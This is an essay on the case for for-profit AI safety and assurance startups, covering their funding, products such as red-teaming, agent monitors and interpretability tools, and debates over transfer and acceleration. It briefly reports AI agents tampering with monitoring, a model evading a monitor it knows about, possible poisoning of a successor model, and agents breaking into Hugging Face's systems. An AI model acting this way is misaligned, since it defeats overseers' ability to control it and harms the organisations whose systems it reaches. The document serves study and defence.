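# For-profit AI safety: the case for safety and assurance startups

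## What the proposal is and what the startups would sell

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophes that more capable future systems might cause. Most organisations in the field are charities or university groups. Since 2023 a number of writers have proposed that companies do part of this work for profit, mainly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two websites where people in the field publish and debate essays. They propose that companies build tools to test, monitor, secure or certify AI systems and sell them to the firms that make or use those systems, so that customers and investors pay for more safety work than donors could.

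### The terms of the proposal

Most of what these companies would sell falls under AI assurance, meaning tools and services for measuring, testing and certifying whether an AI system behaves as claimed. The term comes from accountancy, and the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* uses it in a similar sense, to mean measuring and evaluating how trustworthy a system is and then communicating the result. That communication is a large part of what the customer pays for, because a bank that wants to use a model has more reason to believe an outsider's tests than the developer's own.

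The argument that safety startups could reduce catastrophic risk relies on differential progress, the idea of speeding up protective technology relative to the dangerous technology it guards against. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, give the example of climate policy, where the early arrival of low-emission technology can limit the damage from older kinds. They credit the concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and think it is useful only where people can foresee which technologies raise or lower a risk and can change when they arrive. This is demanding for a safety startup, because its product has to arrive sooner than it would have without the company and must not speed up the risky technology by as much.

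AI safety work began in non-profits partly because the dangers that worried its pioneers were years away, and no customer would yet pay to address them. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a post by a founder of the research training programme MATS, adds that the movements that popularised the subject grew up around academics and individual engineers, who admired original research more than building organisations. The groups therefore relied on grants, mostly from a few donors. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving (until late 2025 Open Philanthropy) gave about $409 million in 2025, while the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an EA Forum post, likens this to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Coefficient Giving itself, in *AI Safety and Security Need More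 Funders* (2025), asked other donors to correct its blind spots and make their own bets.

Companies can instead seek venture capital, which is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for a share of ownership. Most of these companies fail or stay small, and a few large successes have to pay for the rest. Venture investors therefore look for businesses that could become very big, which rules out much useful safety work that could support only a small consultancy.

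The usual legal form for a company with a mission is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In Delaware, the US state where many startups incorporate, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* also requires directors to consider people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The difference from an ordinary company is clearest when control changes hands. In July 2026 a Delaware court ruled on MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, whose board had accepted a rescue loan that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that the court did not require PBC directors to put the best price for shareholders above everything else, as directors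 of an ordinary company must in such a deal. The form therefore protects directors who choose safety over profit, but it does little to make them choose safety. Under the Delaware Code, the intended beneficiaries have no right to sue. Only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance these interests, and in an unlisted company they need at least 2% of the shares.

### From a failed company to a general argument

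*Retrospective* (Elverlin, 2023), the earliest text in the debate, is a post-mortem of 18 months spent on AISafety.com, a startup that stopped trading in April 2023. The plan was to automate office tasks for other companies with GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, and to receive data for safety research in exchange. Elverlin suspected that language models had a general inability to reason strategically, which would have changed estimates of when they might become dangerous. Office work seemed a good place to look for this limit. For example, if a customer wanted a very profitable order delivered slightly sooner than was possible, a human clerk would bend the procedure, but the team could not persuade GPT-3 to do so.

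Elverlin put in about $55,000, drew no salary and received $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. One large company paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary project that checked Word documents, but the project produced none of the data the research needed. Elverlin also had strong moral objections to advancing AI capabilities and kept the venture as quiet as possible, which made it harder to find money and customers. Then, at about the same time, the customer's own automation department started a competing project, Microsoft was preparing to build language models into Office, and experiments with GPT-4 suggested that the strategic blind spot had only been a weakness of GPT-3.

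The last of these would have ended the research even if the business had succeeded. AISafety.com sold document processing, and its customer had no reason to care about the attached safety research. Most later proposals tried to avoid this problem by making the safety tool itself the product.

- December 2023: Eric Ho, in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, listed eleven possible companies and explained how many of them might earn money.
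- 2024: The consultancy AE Studio, in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, turned the list into a general call, and argued that founders would need investors patient enough to back speculative safety work.
- September 2024: Kran and Vaidheeswaran (2024), in *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?*, proposed criteria for a good company (a profit motive fully aligned with safety, deep technical knowledge, no competition with the leading AI labs) and reported on a weekend hackathon that drew 101 sign-ups and 11 final entries.
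- January 2025: Lukas Petersson, in *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, added a seller's experience from Andon Labs, a company that went through the startup programme Y Combinator.
- November 2025: *AI safety undervalues founders* moved the complaint from money to status, arguing that the field rewards researchers and so drives would-be founders away.
- January 2026: Marius Hobbhahn, in *The case for AGI safety products*, stated the condition under which the whole idea works, and the conditions under which it does harm.
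- March 2026: The training organisation BlueDot Impact, in *AI Safety Needs Startups*, argued that companies inside the AI supply chain learn which safety measures are worth having.

Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour and became a PBC that same month. He uses "AGI safety product" for a product that both makes money and meaningfully increases the safety of very capable AI, meaning systems that can run research projects that would take an expert six months or more. Improving the product for the customer must also improve the safety of frontier AI, so a tool that merely sells well to people worried about AI does not qualify.

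### The kinds of product

Evaluations and red-teaming are the oldest line of business. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and red-teaming is an organised attempt to make it misbehave. The customer gives the testers access to a model, often before release, and tells them what the model should and should not do. The testers write test cases and attacks, partly by hand and partly with other models, then give the customer a record of the failures and tests to repeat on the next version. Gray Swan is one company in this field.

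The buyers are frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), governments, researchers and firms that build services on other people's models. Ho expected few developers to buy, but expected large contracts from those that did, and warned that non-profits were offering evaluations for free. Petersson, who sells mainly to researchers, also found few customers. His solution was to charge more because, he argued, customers for safety work often have no other supplier. Both can be right, since some tests may be available for free and others not, but a company that relies on having few competitors could lose customers if a free tool appears.

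Monitoring is for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code. The customer connects its agents to the monitor, which receives a stream of their actions. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a product that checks coding agents in real time and blocks actions that would leak data, delete a code repository or bring down a live service. A companion tool lets the customer look through current and past sessions. Apollo reports that the monitor catches 93% of high-severity failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions, and adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 100 needless interruptions for every 10,000 harmless actions.

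The buyers are companies that run many agents at once. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), which introduced the product that February, describes their problem as hundreds of agents producing more code than anyone can read. Apollo offers a free version and a paid one for large organisations.

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal workings rather than its answers. The customer therefore has to give access to the model itself and often the data behind it, which is more than a tester would need. Goodfire, the best-known company in this field, released a platform called Silico in April 2026. *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) describes it as a way for engineers to look inside a model during training and adjust its parameters, the settings that determine its behaviour. Goodfire says in *Our Series B* that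 its staff work with customers in a shared environment. The customer gets an account of what the model has learned, changes that correct unwanted behaviour, and monitoring once the model is in use.

Goodfire's customers build or adapt their own models. One example in AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* is Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that needed to detect personal information in several languages. Goodfire sells on cost and performance as much as on safety. In one project, according to its *Understand and debug your AI model*, an intervention cost about a ninetieth as much as having a second language model judge the outputs. In another, feedback from a model's internals produced about 30% more viable candidates for new materials. The materials result is a gain in capability, and its value for safety depends on whether the same methods also expose dangerous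 behaviour.

Security companies protect models and the systems around them. A frontier developer might want to stop thieves from copying its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or to learn how well a new model can hack. A firm that only uses AI wants to know whether outsiders can turn its chatbot against it. The customer gives the security company access to its systems or model, and the company tests them, reports the weaknesses and supplies defences. Irregular, which Hobbhahn lists among the AGI safety products, sells both evaluations and security tools. Theorem instead develops formal verification, which proves mathematically that AI-written code meets its specification. Coefficient Giving supported Theorem as a research non-profit before it became a startup.

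An audit, a certificate or an insurance policy gives the customer something to show other people. An auditor examines a system against stated requirements, a certifier issues a mark if the system or its maker meets them, and an insurer pays for specified losses. The customer may have to hand over training data, the model and records of how it manages the model. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that many firms hesitate to do so because they fear exposing trade secrets or weakening their security. BSI, the British standards body, already sells a service that checks algorithms, models and datasets against technical standards. The AI Underwriting Company, a startup, writes standards for frontier AI risks and sells insurance alongside them.

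Demand for assurance comes from third parties. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence before they invest, insurers take it into account, and purchasing departments are starting to write AI governance into contracts. But a certificate is only as reliable as the method behind it, and the methods are new. The UK government cites an estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

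### Ho's list three years on

When Ho wrote in late 2023, few agents did economically useful work, and he called his own agent ideas a bit early. Several of his eleven ideas have since become businesses. The idea for interpretability software became Goodfire, which Ho runs as chief executive and which was valued at $1.25 billion in 2026. He had imagined a free, open-source package with paid support, but customers must request access to Goodfire's platform, Silico. Red-teaming and evaluations soon attracted many companies, and in September 2024 Kran and Vaidheeswaran cited more than 20 startups evaluating models. Monitoring had competitors from the start, since Arthur and Arize had each raised roughly $50–100 million to monitor older kinds of machine learning. Apollo entered later with a product for monitoring agents.

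Ho's auditing idea combined software that tracks a customer's compliance with tests for dangerous capabilities, though he allowed that separate firms might end up doing the two jobs. That has largely happened, with the AI Underwriting Company working on standards and insurance while specialists such as Irregular test models.

Test-management software supports the proposal less well, because non-profit bodies built Inspect and Docent, two tools that Hobbhahn singles out for running evaluations and examining agents' behaviour. He thinks companies could have built them, though. Ho also wanted a framework that would restrict agents to a fixed set of permitted actions. Apollo's monitor does part of this from outside the agent by letting customers write their own rules.

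The remaining ideas have no clear counterpart among the companies that Hobbhahn names. They include a personal security agent that warns people about scams, software that spots malicious behaviour on websites, and an expert data-labelling service to compete with Scale AI. His list is short, and ordinary technology firms may well sell such things without calling them AI safety. Ho's proposal to automate a job such as recruiters' phone interviews, and to do safety research along the way, comes closest to what Elverlin had already tried. But Ho required that the product be unable to advance without the research, a condition AISafety.com had not met. *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, by a founder who looked for such a business, reports that large enough markets were hard to find outside cybersecurity and evaluations. When it was written, the founder was moving towards a non-profit.

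## How selling safety tools is supposed to reduce risk

The argument for safety startups has five parts. Companies can raise more money than charities, and raise it faster. Their sales show which tools people need. A commercial tool spreads further than a research paper, and governments can require companies to use it. Automated safety research will soon need more computing power than donors can easily pay for, which is another reason to raise money from investors. Finally, ordinary firms will not build these tools soon enough, so people who worry about extreme risks have to found the companies themselves.

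BlueDot makes most of this argument, and Hobbhahn adds the point about computing power. The steps are mainly reasons why a safety company might succeed commercially. Whether that success would make very capable AI safer depends on what Hobbhahn calls transfer, which is how much solving today's customers' problems also helps with extreme risks from later systems.

### Money and customers

BlueDot values venture capital for its speed and variety as well as its size. A company that loses one investor can approach many others, while a charity may have no other funders. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* gives the example of the FTX Future Fund, which granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months and then collapsed in 2022. Companies can also offer shares to their staff, and founders who become rich may later fund more safety work. But BlueDot admits that a company can find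 other investors only if it has a strong business case, so its founder depends on sales instead of donors' opinions. The benefit is also smaller if the new companies hire mainly from safety non-profits.

BlueDot thinks that depending on sales is healthy because a company soon notices when nobody is buying, whereas a grant-funded group can work on the wrong problem for years as long as it persuades grant-makers and other researchers. Kat Woods, quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, counters that customers usually care about their own lives and not about whether a purchase improves the world, so a company can move quickly in the wrong direction. AE Studio concedes part of this in a footnote to *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, warning that a founder who relies on customers is grounded in society's perception of reality rather than in reality itself.

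The difference matters most for catastrophes, because no customer has lived through one and learned what protection was worth. Even ordinary damage is hard to price. Apollo Research reports that security buyers struggle to judge the value of its monitor because the cost of a particular bad action is hard to estimate. Poor sales could therefore mean that a tool is useless or that buyers underestimate the danger.

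Customers provide money, and Hobbhahn expects that working with them will also show companies many real failures that outside researchers would never come across. One commenter on his post agreed but pointed out that the most useful examples might contain a customer's private code, which would make them hard to share.

### From a paper to a product

A research paper helps only if an executive or politician understands it and believes in the risk. BlueDot argues that turning the same idea into a product makes adopting it a budget decision, and that governments can mandate safety products once companies are able to buy them.

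BlueDot's historical examples only partly support this. Volvo spread the three-point seat belt by giving away the patent. WhatsApp and Apple added encryption and secure storage to products that people already used for other reasons, but a startup that sells only safety has no such audience. Cloudflare is a closer match, since it began by delivering web pages and later became an important security company. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post recommended that founders take a similar route by first building whatever sells, then returning to safety with more money and staff, though this can easily lead to mission drift.

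BlueDot compares safety checks outside the frontier developers to fraud checks on card payments. When a shopper taps a card, the request passes from the shop's reader to a payment processor, a card network and a bank. The bank releases the money, but other companies in the chain may find it easier to stop fraud. Similarly, a request to an AI application passes through filters and monitoring software before reaching the developer's model, and an agent's action may pass through several more services before it takes effect.

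The comparison works well for ordinary use. A customer's monitor can stop an agent from deleting a database regardless of how the developer trained it, and the customer knows best which databases matter. But a company that runs its own model internally doesn't have to route it through anyone else's software. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during this internal use, long before release, for example if a model tries to poison its successor. Apollo points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose so early in development that tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

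Payment companies also have rules about who bears the loss from fraud, so they have a reason to pay for fraud checks. The law on AI agents is less settled. Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley was still asking in September why developers should not pay for the damage their systems cause.

Safety companies can work inside a frontier developer only if the developer lets them in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that it would admit four outside groups, the companies Apollo and Goodfire and the non-profits METR and Transluce, so groups evidently did not have to sell products to be admitted. Within weeks Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work to "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety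 Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

### Paying for automated research

Hobbhahn expects much safety research to be automated. Software would design tests of a model, run them and use the results to write better ones, and similar systems would handle attacks and monitoring. When he wrote in January 2026, this work still needed too much human help to absorb a large budget, but he thought an organisation might be able to spend $10–100 million on computing for it in 2026 or 2027. Once a method clearly improves with more computing, the main obstacle is money, and he guesses that, on average, venture investors provide it faster than donors.

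Investors will fund the automated work only where it also has customers, and Hobbhahn wants philanthropists to fund the part that mainly produces research. Selling the research system itself also carries a risk, because a system that can do safety research can probably do other AI research too. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues that improving models at alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) is extremely similar to improving them at capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. Monitoring carries less of this risk because the extra computing is used to judge what agents do.

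### Whether someone else would build it

A safety-minded founder adds little if ordinary firms would soon build the same product, but BlueDot argues that markets leave obvious gaps unfilled for years. People had paid online since the 1990s, but Stripe, which made it easy for programmers to accept payments, dates only from 2010. Slack appeared in 2013, decades after the first online messaging. BlueDot adds that even if a safety product is bound to appear, a founder might bring it to market six months sooner.

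Stripe and Slack do show that a profitable idea can go a long time without anyone carrying it out well. But they are famous successes picked in hindsight, and their customers wanted convenience, which they could judge for themselves. Neither case shows that the founder must care about anything beyond the product, which Hobbhahn argues separately. The people who best understand extreme risks mostly work at non-profits or frontier developers, he writes, and a firm without them would struggle to prepare for dangers that have not yet appeared. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* uses Character.AI, a chatbot company, as an example of how firms behave without such preparation. The company announced new safety features only after families had sued it.

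Apollo introduced its agent monitor, Watcher, in February 2026 and soon faced competition from AI developers. By July, Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* had reported a test of the monitor that Anthropic built for its own coding agent, and in September Apollo tested OpenAI's equivalent. The developers had therefore filled much of the gap in agent monitoring themselves, at least for their own agents. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* mentions vulnerabilities that the September test found and that OpenAI is now working to fix. Apollo's knowledge clearly helped here, but it did so through testing a developer's system, which a non-profit can also do.

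BlueDot offers "six months sooner" as an illustration and does not estimate how much sooner any real company has made a product available. Six months could matter a great deal if companies would otherwise run dangerous agents unprotected. It matters much less if the product becomes important only once AI systems are far stronger, because competitors will have caught up by then.

### Why everything depends on transfer

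A company could raise money, sell a popular product and beat its competitors to market without reducing any extreme risk. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn therefore sets five requirements for a product aimed at AGI (artificial general intelligence):

1. It speeds up safety work directly, and by more than it speeds up AI in general. An example is better testing software for the alignment teams at frontier developers.
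2. There is a clear hypothesis for why it would make AGI-level systems safer.
3. It leads to safer use of advanced agents, for instance through monitoring and control.
4. Feedback from the market makes frontier AI safer, so that work for customers does not pull the company away from the frontier.
5. It is profitable.

The second and fourth requirements depend on transfer, and Hobbhahn distinguishes two kinds. Transfer in time means that work on today's systems still helps with later ones. He expects AI that can automate AI research to be a scaled-up version of current models, with long training on increasingly lengthy tasks and perhaps better memory. If so, testing software would need only modest changes. Monitors would keep some value even if people could no longer follow a model's written reasoning, because the model would still act on other systems through readable code and commands.

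Transfer in problem means that customers' problems overlap with extreme risks. Few companies worry that a model is secretly plotting against its developer, but many worry about leaks of private information. Hobbhahn sees two ways that work on common concerns can help with the rarer ones. Sometimes both need the same breakthrough in method. For example, a reliable way to read a model's internal workings would reveal many kinds of fault. In other cases the same solution applies to both, such as access controls that limit what a dishonest employee can reach and would also limit a misaligned AI.

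He says the argument depends on transfer. Without it, a company's advantages of fast feedback and plentiful money would only make it better at something irrelevant, while the product took staff away from research. In his view, anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on progress in theory should reject the whole idea.

Customers may also buy a fix that works on current models but fails on stronger ones. AE Studio calls this a serious worry but thinks researchers could probably detect when a method begins to break down, though it concedes that this would be harder if capabilities rose very rapidly. It also thinks a demonstrated failure would convince more people than a theoretical warning, and that repeated repairs might turn a weak method into one that lasts.

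Apollo's research has since given reasons to doubt that safety work on current models will transfer to later ones. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that tests of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", and that Apollo now prioritizes studying how scheming, or covert pursuit of a model's own goals, might arise in future systems. In September, Hobbhahn's *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading. This is compatible with his earlier argument, since testing software can stay useful after a particular test has stopped working. But a safety company must keep rebuilding its methods, even when customers are content with the old ones.

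### Two cases: coding agents and theory

Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most obvious candidate for an AGI safety product. Apollo's Watcher checks an agent's actions in up to three stages. In Apollo's own traffic, fixed rules settle about 55% of actions at once. A cheap language model examines the others and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger model, which makes the final decision. The models grade each action from 1 (entirely harmless) to 10 (catastrophic to the organisation).

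Some of the failures that Watcher looks for damage the user's systems, such as a data leak or a deleted database. Others show that the agent no longer follows the user's intentions, such as tampering with the monitoring. Apollo Research reports that most failures today are of the first kind, but expects loss of control over agents to become more common as they work for longer on their own. The problem Watcher addresses today therefore transfers fairly well to more advanced AI, because customers pay for protection against accidents they already fear, and the same monitor looks for the behaviour that would matter most in a much more capable system.

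Watcher therefore meets the third requirement and plausibly meets the second. It is less certain to meet the fourth, because customers dislike interruptions. In *Watcher is now self-serve*, Apollo Research notes that people get around security that slows them down, and promises to interrupt only when it matters. At the default threshold of 6, an action graded 5 goes ahead, and one of Apollo's examples of a 5 is an agent reading password files for no reason related to its task. That default may suit a busy engineering team, and the action stays in the customer's records, but a researcher who wanted early signs of misalignment might choose a stricter setting.

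In Apollo's test, Watcher caught every failure of the two highest grades. Apollo's staff made the test set by inserting failures into records of real coding sessions (1,965 actions from 900 sessions), and a model that knew about the monitor could avoid actions that looked like these failures. Apollo also reports that Watcher processes trillions of tokens (small units of text) a month, which shows heavy use but not whether the business makes money.

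Agent foundations is a theoretical field that uses mathematics to study what it means for a system to have beliefs, pursue goals and make decisions. Its results need not depend on how engineers build a particular model, so it may satisfy the second requirement better than a monitor does. *What just happened?* favours it even for current neural networks. But it yields nothing to sell, and customer feedback could not show a mathematician that a definition of agency was wrong, so a company would be under constant pressure to do something else. Hobbhahn therefore thinks that institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should stay non-profit, along with most work on AI governance, where consultants might earn a living but products are hard to build. For unclear cases, he suggests six months of funding that would become an investment if a business emerged and a donation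 if it did not.

### Safety as the removal of a brake

Even a tool that works may do harm if it persuades companies to use more AI. A commenter on BlueDot's post argued that the difficulties of AI development, including misalignment, do much to slow it. In the commenter's view, more reliable models would make mass surveillance and highly persuasive advertising easier, and a developer with a new alignment technique might just move faster at the same level of risk. BlueDot's side replied that money, national security and a general bias towards building drive the AI race, so fewer obvious mistakes would have little effect on it.

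A commenter on Hobbhahn's post worried that monitors could increase AI developers' revenue, since companies might use fewer agents without them. The commenter suggested asking whether a project could equally come from the capabilities team of an AI company that cared about safety only as far as it needed to make money. Hobbhahn accepted that good monitors probably make commercial AI more effective. But he thought faster coding at ordinary firms would do little to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people already work on full-time. His answer addresses technical progress better than revenue, which helps pay for the next model. Another commenter saw the commercial value as a benefit, because safety work that makes AI more useful attracts more investment.

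If Anthropic and OpenAI supply monitors for their own agents anyway, an independent monitor does little to accelerate AI, but it also adds less protection. A founder cannot consistently use this argument to dismiss the acceleration while still claiming that the company's protection is essential.

The Hugging Face break-in gives the objection some support. It led to a lawsuit and featured prominently in a Senate hearing, so visible failures can evidently create pressure for regulation. But relying on accidents to create that pressure is a poor safeguard against an accident too large to recover from.

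### Safety research that advances capabilities

Safety research can also directly make AI more capable. *What just happened?* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Alignment researchers developed it partly as a step towards supervising stronger systems, and it helped turn language models into popular products. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations instead.

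AE Studio replies that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so anything a safety startup accidentally added to capabilities would be negligible. One coauthor guessed that voluntary restraint slows capabilities by at most 5%, even allowing for safety researchers having more influence than their numbers suggest, and probably halves progress on safety. Neither figure is backed by data. Headcount can also mislead, since the small group of researchers behind RLHF had a very large effect.

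AE Studio also cites its own survey of over 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% at least somewhat opposed banning alignment research that has "some probability" of also making AI more capable. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop put the full sample at about 125 in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. *Survey for alignment researchers!* explains that AE Studio recruited respondents through an open online call and donated to charity in return for responses. The respondents were therefore self-selected and may not represent the field.

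The question's wording matters more than the sample, because almost any useful research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities. A person could reject this ban and still oppose a project that was likely to speed AI up a great deal. The respondents were also judging a rule that would have restricted their own work. Their answers are evidence of what alignment researchers considered acceptable in 2024, but they cannot settle whether such research reduces risk on balance. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* also reports that the researchers wrongly predicted that their colleagues would see safety and capabilities work as incompatible. Some would-be founders may therefore have held back to respect a taboo that most of the respondents did not share.

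## Who funds the companies and how large the market is

People who want to start a safety company rarely have customers, and many lack a co-founder or even an idea. Several programmes help them, and a few specialised funds invest in the resulting companies. Larger investors usually invest once there is a product.

### Programmes for new founders

BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* requires the smallest commitment. Two potential co-founders spend five days in San Francisco at BlueDot's expense, working on a problem in AI safety, and can then pitch for a grant of up to $200,000. For a London round that took applications until 26 May 2026, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed an immediate $5,000 for a strong pitch and up to $45,000 more after two weeks of progress, with BlueDot taking no shares. Exona, a startup that prices the risks of AI models, came from the first group of seven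 participants. BlueDot gave it £50,000, and it soon raised more elsewhere. The programme has now taken 50 people and reports over $10 million in outside funding.

BlueDot has argued publicly for safety startups, but it tells applicants that a non-profit is often the best fit. It says the incentives to do good align well with the incentives to grow a business only "in rare cases". It accepts both kinds of organisation, so the $10 million is weak evidence of how companies in particular have done.

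Catalyze Impact, itself a non-profit, also accepts both. It helps founders test whether they work well together, finds them mentors, pays a stipend on request and introduces them to possible funders. Its pilot programme, in London in the winter of 2024–25, produced eleven organisations. In its application on Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects, Catalyze had aimed for at least 30% of the organisations to raise over $1 million each within a year. It now counts about 15 organisations in all and reports that most have raised six or seven figures. That range runs from $100,000 to nearly $10 million, so it doesn't show whether Catalyze met its target.

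Seldon Lab works only with companies and invests in them. Its 2025 pilot offered each one $500,000 to $1 million, according to *Build the Future of AI Safety*. For the second batch, in early 2026, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security* lists a maximum of $500,000, three months in San Francisco and introductions to customers. Six teams presented at Seldon Lab's demo day that April. The companies in the first batch, including Petersson's Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, together raised over $10 million and made sales to Anthropic and xAI.

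When Seldon Labs was raising money for its second batch on Manifund, a commenter asked how much of this would have happened anyway. Esben Kran, a co-founder of Seldon, replied that the programme was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment, or roughly a twentieth of what the companies raised. Kran also credited it with Workshop Labs' successful funding round and with keeping out a predatory investor. Andon Labs had already been through Y Combinator, so Seldon deserves only part of the credit for that company.

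Luthien, which builds tools for controlling coding agents and was among Catalyze's eleven organisations, began as a non-profit. It says it became a PBC partly because Seldon's entry rule required a for-profit structure. It also found grants too slow for a market in which coding agents were spreading quickly, and it was still waiting for the US tax authority to settle its tax-deductible status. The founders' shares carry seven times the normal votes. The company's charter allows an outside body to appoint a director to guard the mission, but the founders have put off the appointment and set no deadline. Luthien might have become a company without Seldon, but a rise in the number of safety companies is still weak evidence that founders have come to prefer the for-profit form, because some choose it to get funding.

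Entrepreneurs First, which recruits people before they have a company, was a general technology investor before it began funding work on AI safety. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced a London programme for "defensive acceleration", which covers protection from pandemics and cyberattacks as well as from AI. Participants received living expenses for 12 weeks. Entrepreneurs First then offered the most promising teams $125,000 for 8% of the company, valuing it at about $1.6 million, and another $125,000 that turns into shares at a price set by later investors. It still invests on these terms and gives each founder £6,000 at the start. It says it has supported hundreds of founders, a figure that covers all its programmes.

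The venture firm Fifty Years takes no fees or shares from participants in 5050, a 14-week course that helps scientists and engineers start companies. Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future* describes a newer AI safety track in the programme, which has helped launch 78 companies across many fields. ARIA, a British public research agency, helps pay for the UK version. ARIA's *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years* reports 86 participants and 26 companies, which have raised over £7.75 million, an average of about £300,000 each. These companies work on all kinds of advanced technology, so the figures don't show whether safety products find buyers.

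All five programmes measure success mainly by money raised. BlueDot complained that grant-funded groups can survive for years by persuading funders. A startup with investors but few customers can also survive this way.

### Specialist funds, AI developers and public money

Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco firm, invests only in AI assurance. It launched its first fund in 2024, and its second received $2.5 million from DNV, a company best known for certifying ships and industrial equipment. The second fund's first three investments were Apollo Research; Workshop Labs, which builds private AI systems for people with sensitive data; and Alien Labs, which verifies the identity of humans and AI agents.

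Early funding comes from a fairly small circle. One of Juniper's partners advises Seldon, and Workshop Labs came out of Seldon's first batch. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both invests in the field and donates to it. His firm Metaplanet co-led a $2.2 million round for Sequent, a company that proves mathematically that software obeys its safety rules (Dina, 2026, *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*). He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave Seldon $53,000. The wide choice of investors BlueDot expects is therefore more visible in later rounds.

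AI developers also invest in safety startups. Anthropic took part in a $50 million round for Goodfire in 2025. Makers of trust and safety tools can apply to a $100 million fund that Anthropic runs with the venture firm Menlo Ventures, according to the *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for new safety organisations. Mozilla Ventures, which looks for trustworthy AI companies, has backed Galtea, a startup that tests AI agents.

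Governments have contributed much less. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes an £11 million fund, announced in September 2025, that supports research, pilots and prototypes and focuses on methods that would work for highly capable AI. The fund is roughly a tenth of what Goodfire raised in a single round.

### What the companies have raised and sold

B Capital led Goodfire's funding round in February 2026, and Juniper took part. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* gives the amount as $150 million. Irregular announced $80 million in funding in September 2025, and the AI Underwriting Company announced $15 million in July 2025.

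Alice, an Israeli company formerly called ActiveFence, raised $140 million in August 2026, bringing its total to $280 million. *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026) reports that Alice's chief executive valued it at close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers put it at $700–800 million. Alice spent eight years cataloguing the worst material on the internet and now uses that archive to attack AI models before release. It entered the market with a business and data that a new safety startup would struggle to match. Its success is some evidence that ordinary firms will build red-teaming tools without the AI safety movement.

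These sums show what investors hope for. Private companies seldom publish their revenue, and their customer lists are a poor substitute because a famous customer may be paying very little. Alice's customers include Anthropic, Google and Cohere, but that doesn't show how much they pay. AISafety.com also had a large company as a customer, and it paid $1,300 a month.

Larger companies have bought several firms in this market. In 2024, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested and protected AI models. In 2025, the security company Check Point bought Lakera, which made guardrails for AI applications. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, a maker of testing tools. The consultancy Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) describes Gryphon's earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic on tests for chemical, biological and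 nuclear dangers. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects large security companies to buy many more startups to broaden what they sell.

OpenAI has considered much larger purchases. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken several times with Goodfire that summer, while staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The price would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. A month earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* had reported early talks to buy the security firm Trail of Bits.

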